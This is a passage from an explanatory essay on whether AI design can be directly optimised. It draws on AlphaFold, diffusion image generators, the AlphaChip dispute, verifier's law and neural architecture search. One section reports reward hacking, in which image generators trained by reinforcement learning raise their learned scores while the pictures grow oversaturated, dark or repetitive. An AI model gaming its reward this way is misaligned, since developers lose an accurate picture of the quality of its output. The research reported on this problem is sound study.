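The contest led to another redesign. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Applying and improving AlphaFold at CASP14*, report that the team entered the category that allows human intervention. Researchers took weekly turns checking the predictions, and the team submitted almost all of them unaltered. The network had trained on pieces of at most 256 residues, and it left part of one target, an enzyme of 2,180 residues, almost completely unfolded. The team predicted sections of the enzyme separately, then gave most of these predictions back to the network as templates for the whole chain.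 They also looked for a fix that needed no such manual work, and found that further training on pieces of 384 residues was enough. The average score over the enzyme's nine sections was 76.7 for the original full-chain prediction, 85.4 for the submitted version and 86.5 for the retrained network.

During the contest the team could not see those scores, so they relied on the network's confidence, a useful but imperfect proxy. The sections that the network had folded separately had an average confidence of 85.2 and scored 81.6, while the full chain they submitted had a confidence of only 76.9 and scored 85.4. An optimiser that only maximised confidence would have picked the worse prediction. Jumper and colleagues caution against comparing the two confidence figures directly, because confidence in a long chain also reflects doubt about where its sections lie relative to one another.

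Ablations, which remove or change one part of a system to measure what it contributes, give a more systematic record. Jumper and colleagues trained altered versions of AlphaFold 2, compared each with the average of three runs of the full design, and found that many different mechanisms contributed to its accuracy. For example, a network with only one of the two kinds of triangle update still produced accurate structures, but a network with both did better. Other parts mattered little. In the contest, the system had averaged over several random samples of the alignment, but the team later found that dropping this step barely reduced accuracy and made the network eight times faster.

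The team also tested the effect of removing sequence databases, this time without retraining. Removing one large collection lowered the average CASP14 score by 0.4 points, and removing another lowered it by 0.7. Removing both lowered it by 6.1, because either could largely make up for the loss of the other. Testing the databases only one at a time would have suggested that neither mattered much. Interactions like this make design hard to optimise piece by piece, whether a person or a program does the testing.

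*The AlphaFold2 Method Paper*, a technical commentary, lists many design options, such as new loss functions, recycling and templates, and observes that DeepMind seems to have used them all. Jumper's slide on which parts mattered reads "All of it". These summaries are informal, but they fit the ablations and suggest that the gain came from many ideas working together. Testing a complete design was also slow, because one full training run took about a week on 128 processor cores, plus four days of fine-tuning.

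A second team soon came close to AlphaFold 2's accuracy with a different network. *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network* describes how academic researchers tried several architectures based on related ideas. The best one processed the sequence, the distances and the coordinates in three connected tracks. The researchers had the advantage of knowing that high accuracy was possible and roughly how DeepMind had reached it.

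### What AlphaFold left unsolved, and its successors

AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's final shape but not how the chain folds into it, which is another part of the protein folding problem. It is much less accurate when it finds fewer than about 30 related sequences, or when a chain's shape depends mainly on contact with other proteins. Some stretches of protein have no fixed shape, so no single structure can describe them. AlphaFold 2 often gives these disordered regions low confidence scores.

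Proteins that switch between shapes pose a related difficulty. One CASP14 target was a transporter, which opens towards either the inside or the outside of the cell. AlphaFold's first five predictions were almost identical. To get the other form, the team had to cut the alignment from 5,702 sequences to 30 and supply templates of that form. The network had learned to produce the structure most likely to appear in the Protein Data Bank, which was too narrow an objective for this protein.

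AlphaFold 3, which DeepMind released in 2024, extended prediction to complexes that include DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. CASP16, the 2024 contest, tested it independently. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025) reports almost no further improvement on single proteins, because most predictions already agree with experiment about as well as experimental error allows. Predictions of complexes were good but probably still short of that limit, and complexes involving antibodies remained difficult. *AlphaFold3 at CASP16* (Elofsson, 2025) found AlphaFold 3 slightly better than AlphaFold 2 on protein complexes, but the difference disappeared when AlphaFold 2 generated very many candidates to choose from.

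Predictions of RNA structure were much worse. Over 42 targets, the best deep learning methods did no better than traditional ones, and almost every prediction was poor unless a related structure was available. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think the most likely reason is that the Protein Data Bank contains far fewer RNA structures than protein structures. If so, the techniques that worked for proteins depended heavily on decades of laboratory measurements, and better network design has not yet made up for the shortage of such data on RNA.

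Most claims since then come from the developers. The Decoder's *Google's AI drug discovery spinoff Isomorphic Labs claims major leap* reports the company's claim that its new system doubles AlphaFold 3's accuracy on unfamiliar pairings of proteins and small molecules. In May 2026 the research organisation Biohub (2026) released ESMFold2, an open model that it says leads standard benchmarks for interactions between proteins, including antibodies and their targets. The Scientist's *AlphaFold Can Now Predict Protein Complex Structures at Scale* reports that the public AlphaFold database, which already held more than 200 million single structures, has gained almost two million predicted complexes.

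OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports that its general language models matched or beat specialised ones on most of the company's computational tests, using only reasoning and general-purpose code. They were still clearly weak at predicting complete protein structures, the task AlphaFold was built for.

### How a network learns to turn noise into pictures

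AlphaFold 3 places its atoms by diffusion, the technique behind many text-to-image generators. Diffusion training starts with a real picture, adds random noise to it, and teaches a network to work out what the noise was. If x₀ is the original picture, stored as a list of numbers, and ε is random noise of the same size, the noisy picture is

xₜ = √aₜ × x₀ + √(1 − aₜ) × ε.

The number aₜ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step t increases, so xₜ ranges from an almost clean picture to almost pure noise. The network receives xₜ, the step t and the caption c. It outputs a guess, ε̂, and gradient descent lowers the squared error

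loss = ‖ε − ε̂(xₜ, t, c)‖².

If a pixel has the value 0.8, the noise is −0.5 and aₜ = 0.25, the noisy pixel is 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.866 × 0.5, or about −0.03. If the network predicts noise of −0.3, its squared error is 0.04. Reversing the first formula with that prediction gives a clean pixel of about 0.45, which is too dark. Lowering this error over very many pictures and noise levels forces the network to learn which patterns are plausible in pictures, because it cannot separate noise from picture otherwise.

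To generate a picture, the program starts with pure noise, uses the network to estimate the noise, removes part of it and repeats, often for a few dozen steps. The early steps settle the broad layout and the later ones fill in the detail. Many systems do this on a compressed version of the picture to save computing, then expand it at the end.

The caption enters through a text encoder, a network that turns words into lists of numbers. Attention then lets each region of the picture draw on the words that concern it. Trained this way, generators tend to follow captions only loosely, and the usual remedy is classifier-free guidance. During training, the designers leave out the caption for a small share of the examples, so the same network learns to guess the noise both with and without one. During generation, the program computes both guesses and exaggerates the difference:

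guided guess = ε̂(xₜ, t, none) + w × [ε̂(xₜ, t, c) − ε̂(xₜ, t, none)].

With w = 1, this is the ordinary guess with the caption. If the guess for a pixel is 0.2 without the caption and 0.3 with it, then w = 5 gives 0.7.

Bayes' rule explains why this helps. The probability of a picture x given a caption c is proportional to p(x) × p(c | x), which is how plausible the picture is multiplied by how well the caption fits it. Guidance roughly replaces this with p(x) × p(c | x)ʷ. If the caption is twice as probable for one picture as for another, this favours the first picture by a factor of 2 when w = 1 and 32 when w = 5. Higher values of w therefore give a closer match to the caption but less variety, and very high values tend to produce harsh, oversaturated colours. Somebody has to choose w, and the best value depends on how they judge the pictures.

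### Scoring a picture without a win condition

The training loss measures how well a network predicts noise, which is a poor guide to whether people will like the result. Developers use three kinds of substitute.

One compares whole collections of pictures. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) passes generated and real pictures through an image-recognition network and compares the statistics of the features that come out. With a single feature, the formula reduces to

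FID = (difference in means)² + (difference in standard deviations)².

If real pictures have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2 on that feature, and generated ones have a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1, the distance is 2. The full version uses about two thousand features and accounts for the correlations between them. A lower distance is better, but a program that copied its training pictures would get an excellent score.

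Another substitute measures how well a picture matches its text. A network trained on captioned pictures converts the picture and the text into two lists of numbers, and the score is high when the lists, treated as vectors, point in a similar direction. A picture can score highly if it contains all the right objects in the wrong arrangement.

Votes are closest to what developers want. People see two pictures made from the same description and choose one. Because votes are slow and expensive, developers train a reward model to predict them. It gives each picture a score r, commonly with the rule

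probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

If the reward model scores picture A one point higher than picture B, people should prefer A about 73 percent of the time. The model can score millions of pictures without new human ratings, so developers can optimise a generator directly for human preference.

### Do image generators surpass people?

The usual evidence comes from blind tests in which people try to tell generated pictures from real ones, and the results vary widely. *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (Kim and Kim, 2026) reports one of the most recent tests, run from August 2025 to January 2026. Each of 1,664 participants judged 20 portraits from a pool of 210 that mixed real photographs with output from ChatGPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3. They were right 85.2 percent of the time on average, compared with about 50 percent expected from guessing.

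*We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025) reported a very different result. Its 165 participants averaged 54 percent accuracy in distinguishing pictures generated by Midjourney from real ones in a public collection. Pavão had deliberately assembled 120 difficult cases and carefully curated the generated pictures. The participants and generators also differed, so selection may not explain the whole gap, but it makes the 54 percent a poor guide to typical output. When a person picks the most convincing pictures, the test partly measures that person's skill as well as the generator's.

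People's ability to recognise a generated picture depends heavily on the picture. In *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025), about 50,000 participants correctly identified 76 percent of generated pictures and 74 percent of real photographs, but accuracy on individual generated pictures ranged from 32 to 99 percent. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) summarises earlier work with similarly mixed results, including one study in which people recognised generated artworks with moderate accuracy and a large international study in which they often did no better than chance across images, audio and text.

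All of these experiments test whether a picture can pass as real or human-made, not whether it is better. A dull generated snapshot can pass as a photograph, and a viewer may recognise a generated painting at once and still prefer it. To support the claim that generators surpass people, a study would need judges to compare pictures that skilled artists and a generator made to the same brief, without knowing which were which. The generator's pictures could not be selected from its best attempts. Contests between generators only rank them against each other, so they don't support the claim either.

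Image generators have a clear advantage in speed and cost. They turn a description into a picture in seconds, so a user can ask for fifty versions and keep one. Whatever the quality of the average picture, people can make pictures they could not otherwise afford.

The training objective is also a reason for caution, because a diffusion model gets its best possible loss by matching the distribution of its training pictures, most of which people made. A model that did this perfectly would produce pictures indistinguishable from those in its training data, and the loss would not reward it for making better ones. AlphaZero's objective was to win, so it had no such limit. An image generator can exceed the average of its training data by combining styles or through guidance, but optimising for better pictures requires a way to score quality, and the reward models are the main attempt to provide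 one.

### When the score rises and the pictures get worse

Developers use reinforcement learning to train generators on these learned scores. But the reward model was trained on a limited set of images, and its scores may be unreliable for the different images the generator soon produces.

Suppose the true quality of a picture depends on its colour saturation s and equals 10s − s², which is highest at s = 5. Voters have only seen pictures with saturations of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, whose true qualities are 0, 9, 16, 21 and 24. A reward model that fits a straight line to these values learns the score 2 + 6s, which ranks every picture in its training set correctly. A generator that raises the saturation to 10 gets a score of 62 for a picture whose true quality is 0.

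Researchers call this reward hacking. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) defines it for images as a rise in reward scores while people judge the pictures to be worse. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) describes a generator trained on HPSv2, a widely used model of human preference. The score rose throughout training, but at around step 160 the pictures became severely oversaturated. With a different reward model, they gradually became unnaturally dark.

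*Pref-GRPO* traces part of the problem to the training method. For each description, the generator makes a group of pictures. Training then subtracts the group's average score from each picture's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. If three pictures score 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, the results are about −1.2, 0 and +1.2. If they score 0.700, 0.701 and 0.702, the results are the same. A gap that is probably noise in the reward model therefore changes the generator as much as a real difference in quality. *Pref-GRPO* proposes replacing the separate scores with comparisons between pairs of pictures in the group, which keeps the rewards further apart.

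*Explore or Converge?* (2026) points to another cause. Diffusion builds a picture in stages, but the usual training applies the same reward to every step, from the rough layout to the last details. According to the paper, this encourages shortcuts that raise the total reward without improving the picture, such as repeated structures and exaggerated local patterns. The pictures also become less varied, because the generator settles on a few kinds that score well.

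*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that combining several reward models only partly prevents reward hacking, even though a picture that exploits one model may do badly on another. Across different reward models, training tended to produce pictures with visible defects that none of the scores penalised enough. People noticed these defects by looking at the pictures, and the researchers then used a small set of examples to train an additional reward model to recognise them. Adding this model to existing training methods produced more realistic pictures.

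## What the solved problems had in common

Chess and protein structure are very different subjects, but optimisation worked on both. Two AI researchers have published short lists of the features that make a problem suitable for optimisation. If AI design has those features, that is a reason to expect optimisation to work on it too, which past successes alone would not give us.

### Hassabis's three features

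Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, said in his Nobel lecture, *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI* (Hassabis, 2024), that he looks for problems with an enormous number of possible combinations to search, a clear objective, and either plenty of data or a fast and accurate simulator. Quartz's *DeepMind wants to find the next miracle material* reports an earlier version of these criteria, for AlphaGo Zero, that included only the simulator and the objective. AlphaFold learned from data, so it could not have met the earlier criteria.

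A system that learns where to look has a large advantage when a problem has too many possibilities to check them all. Go has about 10¹⁷⁰ possible positions, and by one estimate a typical protein could take about 10³⁰⁰ shapes. A computer that had checked a billion Go positions every second since the universe began would have covered about 4 × 10²⁶ of them. The size of the search space doesn't in itself make a problem solvable.

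The other two features make that learning possible. In the published conversation *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), Hassabis describes the method as learning a model of the space from data or simulation, then using the objective to guide a search through it. He suggests that the objective for a natural system might be to minimise free energy, which is thought to be low in a folded protein. AlphaFold 2 was instead trained to match atom positions that laboratories had measured, so the same archive of measurements supplied both its data and its objective. A scientific problem without such an archive may lack two of the three features.

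### Wei's verifier's law

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (Wei, 2025), Jason Wei, then a researcher at OpenAI, compares how hard problems are to solve with how hard their answers are to check. A sudoku takes a long time to solve but very little time to check. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Some claims are harder to check than to make. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but it would take years to find out whether it is healthy.

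Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the easier it is to check solutions to a task, the easier it is to train AI to do that task. He calls the two proportional, which is loose, because he gives no unit for either. He does list five properties that make a task verifiable:

- Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- Checking a solution takes a few seconds.
- A computer can check many solutions at the same time.
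- The result of the check closely tracks the real quality of the solution.
- The check can rank solutions to the same problem, and does not only sort right from wrong.

A task can have the first four properties and still be very hard. Anyone can confirm that 83 and 97 are the factors of 8,051 by multiplying them. Multiplication is still quick when the numbers have many hundreds of digits, but nobody knows a practical way for an ordinary computer to find the factors. A wrong guess gives no hint of where to look next, even if it is close. Wei allows for this by predicting only that AI will solve tasks that are possible to solve and easy to verify. But people often don't know that a task is possible until someone solves it, so the law predicts less than it first appears to.

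Wei notes that even a right-or-wrong check can give a graded score if developers average it over many problems. This only helps if the model solves some of the problems, even just 1 percent, so that training has successes to reinforce. A model that solves none scores zero whatever it outputs. Self-play avoids this difficulty in Go because one side wins every game, however badly both play.

People can also make a task easier to check by doing work beforehand, such as writing an answer key for a mathematics test or test cases for a program. The archive of protein structures was in effect an answer key that took decades to compile.

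Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, makes almost the same claim, writing that a verifiable task is "optimizable directly". Willison (2025) quotes his conditions for the environment in which a system practises: it must be resettable (the system can start again), efficient (the system can make many attempts) and rewardable (each attempt gets a score).

### AI design beside the solved problems

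The table applies these lists to the four tasks and to AI design. The chess figures are for AlphaZero, and the Go figures are for the three-day run of AlphaGo Zero.

| Task | Objective | Cost of one evaluation | Number of evaluations | What people still supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Win, draw or loss | One game, about 4 seconds on one chip | 44 million games in nine hours | Rules, architecture, self-play method |
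| Go | Win or loss | One game; the whole system finished about 19 a second | 4.9 million games in three days | Rules, architecture, self-play method |
| Protein structure | Distance from measured atom positions | Little computing, but months to years to measure each structure | About 170,000 known structures, used repeatedly | Measurements, architecture, training loss |
| Image generation | Error in predicting noise, then scores for human preference | One pass through a network, or one person's vote | Very many; a reward model can score millions of pictures | Captioned pictures, votes, architecture |
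| AI design | Validation loss or a test score for settings, architecture and code; none for research questions | Seconds for a toy network, about 11 days for AlphaFold 2 | Thousands for tiny networks, about 33 a year for AlphaFold 2 on one set of processors | Usually the search space, the score and the problem |

The count of protein structures comes from Hassabis and includes repeated measurements of the same protein. The rows do not use exactly the same unit, because one game scores a single network's moves, while one training run scores a whole design.

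AI design has an enormous search space and an objective for settings, architecture and code. To test a design, a developer runs the real training code, so the simulation is perfectly accurate, but a full-size run is very slow. A small run is fast, but its result is only a proxy for the full-size result. Board games, by contrast, allow tests that are both fast and accurate.

Published papers and code provide plenty of data on AI designs that worked, but researchers seldom publish the designs that failed. A model trained on this data therefore has few examples of what to avoid.

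The last column shows how much AI design people did for the four solved tasks, including the architecture each time.

### Cases that the record leaves out

OECD's *A framework for evaluating the AI-driven automation of science* extends the argument from games to science as a whole. Game-playing programs started out weak and improved until they beat the world champions. AI systems for science may likewise progress from simple experiments to the work of an average scientist, and eventually to that of a Newton or a Darwin. The essay defends the comparison because scientific problems are abstract and narrow in scope, and nature does not try to deceive the experimenter. All of these reasons also apply to AI design.

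The inference depends on scientific ability being a continuum, as the essay acknowledges. The essay also lists what a machine scientist would still have to do, including choosing its research goals and recognising an important discovery. A chess program never chooses its goal, however strong it becomes, so progress from weak to strong play is poor evidence about whether a machine could learn to choose research goals.

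Selection bias is a further problem. Suppose developers try optimisation on 100 tasks, succeed at 30 and become famous for 5. Someone who has heard only of the 5 will think that optimisation always works. Wei's evidence has a similar bias. He supports his law by observing that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them so far. He also says that a benchmark without the first four of his properties would struggle to become popular. If so, the popular benchmarks already leave out the tasks on which AI might have failed.

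Progress on driving has been slow. Quanta Magazine (2018) noted that the objective in games is simply to win, while a self-driving car needs a more nuanced objective. The car has to balance safety, speed, comfort and the law, and people disagree about the right balance. Testing is also slow, because if serious crashes happen once in a million miles, a fleet has to drive many millions of miles to show that a new version has fewer. A simulator could speed this up, but it would have to reproduce the behaviour of other drivers and pedestrians.

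Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities, but only within limited areas. This is level four on the Society of Automotive Engineers scale, which the OECD essay describes. Level five, driving anywhere without human help, is still unsolved. Driving shows that a task with a messy objective can be solved, but only after many years and within narrower limits.

Household robots have progressed less. Robot vacuums are common, but no robot has matched a person at general housework. A robot that breaks a glass can't reset the kitchen and try again, and a program can't easily score whether a room is tidy. Wei thinks the speed of iteration explains why AI has advanced so much faster in the digital world than in the physical one. This favours automating AI design, since nearly all of the work takes place on computers.

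### The dispute over chip placement

Google's system for laying out computer chips is harder to classify, because researchers disagree about whether it succeeded. A chip contains many small cells and large blocks, such as memories, called macros. *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) described the system, later named AlphaChip, which learns where to put the macros. The problem has all the features Hassabis described, since there are a huge number of possible layouts and a program can generate and score them.

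AlphaChip places the macros one at a time on a grid. Another algorithm then places clusters of small cells, and a program estimates the length of the wiring, how densely packed the parts are and how congested the wiring will be. It combines the three estimates into a single score, and a lower score earns a higher reward. The score is a proxy, because the real wiring length, and whether signals arrive on time, become known only after commercial software has completed the rest of the design.

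In *Nature* in 2021, Google's researchers reported that their chip-layout method took under six hours to produce layouts "superior or comparable to those produced by humans in all key metrics". Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* calls the layouts "superhuman" and says Google used them in three generations of its AI chips. In *The False Dawn*, Markov (2023) drew on two separate evaluations and found the method slower and worse than commercial software and simulated annealing, and worse than human designers. Simulated annealing is an old technique that makes random changes to a layout and keeps the improvements. It also accepts some changes for the worse, but less often as it goes on, which helps it escape local maxima.

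Google's researchers replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024) that a critical test had not run their method properly. They said it had skipped the pre-training on earlier chips, used far less computing power, stopped training too soon and chosen unrepresentative chips. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues responded to these objections in a later revision of *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023). They started from the pre-trained network Google had released, ran about ten times as many data-collection jobs as before, doubled the recommended length of training and added chips that use newer technology.

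Annealing had the lowest proxy cost in six of the nine test cases, and versions of AlphaChip had the lowest in the other three. The commercial program produced the shortest wiring in eight. AlphaChip did beat annealing on total timing in six cases. The results for one processor, BlackParrot, show why the choice of measure matters. Lower is better in every column, and "lateness" is the total amount by which signals miss their deadlines.

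| Method | Proxy cost | Wiring (AlphaChip = 100) | Lateness (nanoseconds) | Computing (processor-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 0.970 | 100 | 1,487 | 21,507 |
| Simulated annealing | 0.878 | 87 | 3,013 | 896 |
| Commercial program | 1.024 | 70 | 356 | 2.6 |
| Human expert | 1.263 | 78 | 322 | None given |

On this chip, the ranking by proxy cost is the exact reverse of the ranking by lateness. Other chips did not show a complete reversal, but human experts did better than AlphaChip on the final measures in five of the six cases with larger designs. The task therefore lacks one of Wei's properties, a check that closely tracks real quality.

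The dispute continues. Data Center Dynamics' *Google DeepMind publishes paper refuting criticism of AI chip design platform AlphaChip* reports Google's claim that an investigation by *Nature* found entirely in Google's favour, and Markov's response that none of the major concerns had been addressed. The magazine that published a later version of Markov's critique has since attached an expression of concern to it while investigating its content and disclosures. Cheng and colleagues say that the data and code behind the *Nature* paper were still not fully available in November 2025. In Communications of the ACM, the chip-design researcher Patrick Madden said that Google could settle the matter by running public benchmarks itself, but Google had published no such results by 2026. Google's use of the layouts in its own products shows that they work, but not that they are better than those other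 methods would have produced.

Both sides accept that a program can optimise chip placement, since annealing and the commercial program both do. They disagree about whether reinforcement learning does it better. Even when a problem has every feature on Hassabis's list, a newer learning method can do worse than older algorithms or people, and this could also happen with AI design.

### Where the human work went

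Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, gives a historical reason to favour optimisation anyway. He argues that researchers repeatedly build their own knowledge into AI systems, which helps at first but later holds back progress. Methods that use more computing then overtake these systems, because computing keeps getting cheaper. Besides chess and Go, he cites a 1970s speech-recognition competition in which statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. He names search and learning as the two methods that seem to keep improving with more computing.

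The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied about a week later, in *A Better Lesson*, that human ingenuity had only moved elsewhere. Image-recognition networks worked because people had designed them to recognise an object anywhere in a picture. People also chose the architecture and the training procedure, and put knowledge into the data by labelling it. Brooks calls leaving out this work "sleight of hand". He also points to the costs of computing and electricity, and doubts that ever larger training runs are sustainable.

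Some of the knowledge Brooks defends turned out to be unnecessary. AlphaZero did without the board symmetries that AlphaGo Zero had used. But Brooks is right about the architecture and the training method, as the last column of the comparison table shows. Sutton's examples concern knowledge about the task, such as how to play chess or how people form sounds. They do not show that computing can replace knowledge about how to build a learning system. Sutton himself recommends that people build in "meta-methods" that discover things automatically, which leaves people to invent those methods.

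Brooks's objection also has a limit, because people who work on a general method instead of individual tasks may need less effort for each task. DeepMind's researchers devised the self-play method once and applied it to three games with almost the same settings. If people only had to invent one good method for AI design and could then use it for years, AI design would be largely automated, even though people had invented the method.

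### Skill and intelligence

François Chollet, an AI researcher, made a different objection in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argues that skill at a task says little about intelligence, because developers can "buy" almost any level of skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. Put very simply, it is

intelligence ≈ difficulty of generalising ÷ (prior knowledge + experience),

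averaged over a range of tasks. Suppose two programs start with the same small amount of knowledge and reach the same standard at a game, one after a thousand games and the other after ten million. They have equal skill, but the first is far more intelligent by this definition.

The history of chess supports him. Deep Blue beat the world champion without being able to do anything else intelligent, although according to the OECD essay, people had widely believed that a machine would need general intelligence to do so.

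Chollet's argument refutes the view that these systems are evidence of general intelligence, but the claim that AI design can be directly optimised does not depend on that view. If AI design is a skill, developers may be able to optimise for it directly, as they did for skill at chess, and the resulting system could be narrow and inefficient at learning. People were wrong to think that chess required general intelligence, and they may also be wrong to think that AI design does.

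The amount of training needed is still an obstacle. AlphaZero could play 44 million games to gain its skill, but nobody can carry out 44 million full-size training runs. The task also changes from year to year, unlike the rules of chess. A system trained on one year's design problems will face new architectures, chips and kinds of data the next. It would have to generalise from limited experience, which is what Chollet means by intelligence. His argument therefore does little to weaken the case for directly optimising settings and small networks, but it weakens the case much more for designs unlike those already tried.

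### General models trained on checkable tasks

The specialist systems in the record each needed new training for a new kind of task. Since 2024, developers have increasingly trained general language models on many checkable tasks at once. Wing VC's *How AI Learns Tasks It Can't Verify*, an investor's account, describes the basic procedure, in which the model attempts a problem, a program checks the answer, and training reinforces correct attempts. The reward from such an automatic check is called a verifiable reward.

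Suppose a model attempts a mathematics problem eight times and gets it right twice. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The rule described earlier for image generators subtracts the average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, so each right attempt gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight attempts fail, their rewards are the same, so the model can't learn from comparing them.

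Checking only the final answer can reward a lucky guess or faulty reasoning. Proofs are harder to check, since there is no single correct text to compare them with. One solution is to write the proof in a formal language such as Lean, so that a program can check every step. This confirms that the proof establishes the formal statement, but a person still has to check that the formal statement matches the original problem.

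Results at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students, show the shift from specialist systems to general models. The contest sets six problems worth seven points each. In 2024, Google DeepMind's specialist systems AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 scored 28 out of 42, enough for a silver medal, after people had translated the problems into formal languages. In 2025, general models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35, enough for gold. The olympiad's coordinators graded Google DeepMind's solutions. OpenAI had former medallists grade its own, so the contest did not confirm the score it claimed.

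In Hassabis and Manyika, Hassabis says that the 2025 model converted the problems into formal mathematics and worked towards a verified proof. But Google DeepMind announced at the time that the model worked in ordinary language from start to finish. If the announcement is right, no proof checker confirmed the solutions, and the score depends on the human graders' judgement.

OpenAI's protein-design tests support the same conclusion, but the company ran them itself. Strong results on checkable tasks may also be a poor guide to performance on other work. Wei expects AI to have a "jagged edge", with much greater ability on tasks that are easy to verify. Hassabis said in the 2026 conversation that systems able to solve olympiad problems could still fail at elementary mathematics when someone reworded the question.

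General models remove one obstacle to optimising AI design. An untrained network would propose training programs at random, and almost none would run, so there would be almost no successes to reinforce. A language model that has already learned to code can write many working programs from the start, and training can then favour the ones that give better results.

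## Automated search for network architectures and learning rules

Researchers began automating parts of AI design before language models could write training code. They used narrower programs that pick designs from a human-defined set, train them, and use their scores to choose what to try next. Some search for architectures and others for learning rules, two of the three components of Clune's AI-generating algorithm.

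### One optimisation inside another

Let a stand for the design and w for the network's weights, another name for its parameters. T is the training loss and V the validation loss. Liu, Simonyan and Yang (2018), in *DARTS*, write the problem in two levels, which in this notation are:

minimise V(ŵ(a), a) over a, where ŵ(a) is the w that minimises T(w, a).

The inner level is ordinary training, which finds the best weights for one design. The outer level compares designs by how well they do on validation data after training.

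Liu and colleagues give a toy case in which one number, a, represents the design and another, w, represents the weights. The training loss is (w − a)² and the validation loss is aw − 2a + 1. Training makes w equal to a, so the validation loss after training is a² − 2a + 1, or (a − 1)². The best design is therefore a = 1, with a loss of 0. If the outer optimiser treats w as fixed when it changes a, it uses a slope of w − 2 and stops only when w reaches 2. Since training keeps w equal to a, it settles on a = 2, where the loss is 1. To find a = 1, it has to account for how changing the design would change the trained weights.

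This means the outer level takes a lot of computation. A real network has no formula for ŵ(a), so the direct way to score a design is to train it. Many choices, such as the type of layer, are also discrete. A program can't adjust them slightly as it can a learning rate, so it often has no slope to follow. The number of possible networks also grows exponentially with their depth and width, as *Bilevel Optimization for Neural Architecture Search* (2026) points out.

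Searches over settings such as the learning rate have the same structure, and random search is hard to beat there. *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (Li and Talwalkar, 2019) combines random search with early stopping. The program trains many random candidates briefly, keeps the best quarter, trains those four times as long, and repeats. Starting from 256 candidates and one pass through the data, five rounds take at most 1,280 passes, compared with 65,536 if every candidate were given 256 passes. This reduction depends on early results predicting final ones well.

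### Zoph and Le's controller

*Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (Zoph and Le, 2016) popularised modern architecture search. Its main test used CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. One neural network, the controller, generated descriptions of other networks, which the researchers then trained to classify the photographs.

The controller made one choice at a time. For each layer, it chose a height and a width of 1, 3, 5 or 7 for the filters (small pattern detectors that slide across the picture). It also chose whether to use 24, 36, 48 or 64 filters, and which earlier layers would feed into that layer. The filter choices alone give 64 options per layer, or about 10²⁷ possible 15-layer networks.

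The program then trained the described network for 50 passes through 45,000 pictures and measured its accuracy on 5,000 others. The reward R was the cube of that accuracy. Finally, the controller's parameters moved in proportion to

(R − b) × slope of log P,

where P is the probability the controller had given to the design and b is a running average of past results. Suppose b is 0.70. A design with 90 percent accuracy earns a reward of 0.729, so the controller becomes more likely to make the same choices again. A design with 85 percent accuracy earns 0.614, and its choices become less likely.

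Zoph and Le trained 12,800 networks in this way, 800 at a time on 800 graphics processors (GPUs). A survey, *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), puts the duration at two weeks, which comes to about 11,200 GPU-days.

The best network the controller found had an error rate of 4.47 percent. People had decided where to put the two pooling layers, which shrink the picture, and had grouped the other layers into blocks of three. Zoph and Le then added 40 filters to every layer, which reduced the error rate to 3.65 percent. A hand-designed network of the same general kind had reached 3.74 percent, and the best hand-designed network in their comparison 3.46 percent. The search had therefore come close to the best human work, with human help before and after it. When the controller also chose how far the filters move at each step, the error rate was slightly higher, at 6.01 percent compared with 5.50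 percent when it did not.

They also searched for a recurrent cell, a unit that a network applies to each word of a text in turn. They measured its performance by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options left when a model predicts the next word. Their cell reached 62.4, compared with the previous best of 66.0. But by 2018, researchers had brought the LSTM, a hand-designed cell from 1997, down to about 58 through better tuning and training, according to figures that Liu and colleagues collected.

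### Evolution, weight sharing and gradients

Later programs made the problem smaller by searching for a single small block of layers, called a cell, and stacking copies of it to build the network. People decided how to stack the copies. The program could use a short stack during the search and train a longer one at the end.

Evolution is one way to search for cells. The program keeps a population of designs, takes a few at random, copies the best of them with a random change, and discards the oldest design in the population. This kind of search produced AmoebaNet. A small version of AmoebaNet had an error rate of 2.55 percent on CIFAR-10, but the search took 3,150 GPU-days.

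Weight sharing takes far less compute than training each design separately. The program trains one large network that contains every candidate as a part, and tests each candidate with weights from that network. One such method, ENAS, needed only half a GPU-day. The test is only a proxy, however, because a candidate might do better or worse with weights of its own.

DARTS, the method of Liu and colleagues, also shares weights but replaces the discrete choice of operation with a mixture. Suppose a connection in the cell could use operation A, B or C, with adjustable scores of 2, 1 and 0. The program raises e to each score and divides each result by the total, which gives shares of about 67, 24 and 9 percent. The connection then mixes the outputs of the three operations in those proportions. Small changes to the scores cause small changes in the loss, so gradient descent can adjust the scores.

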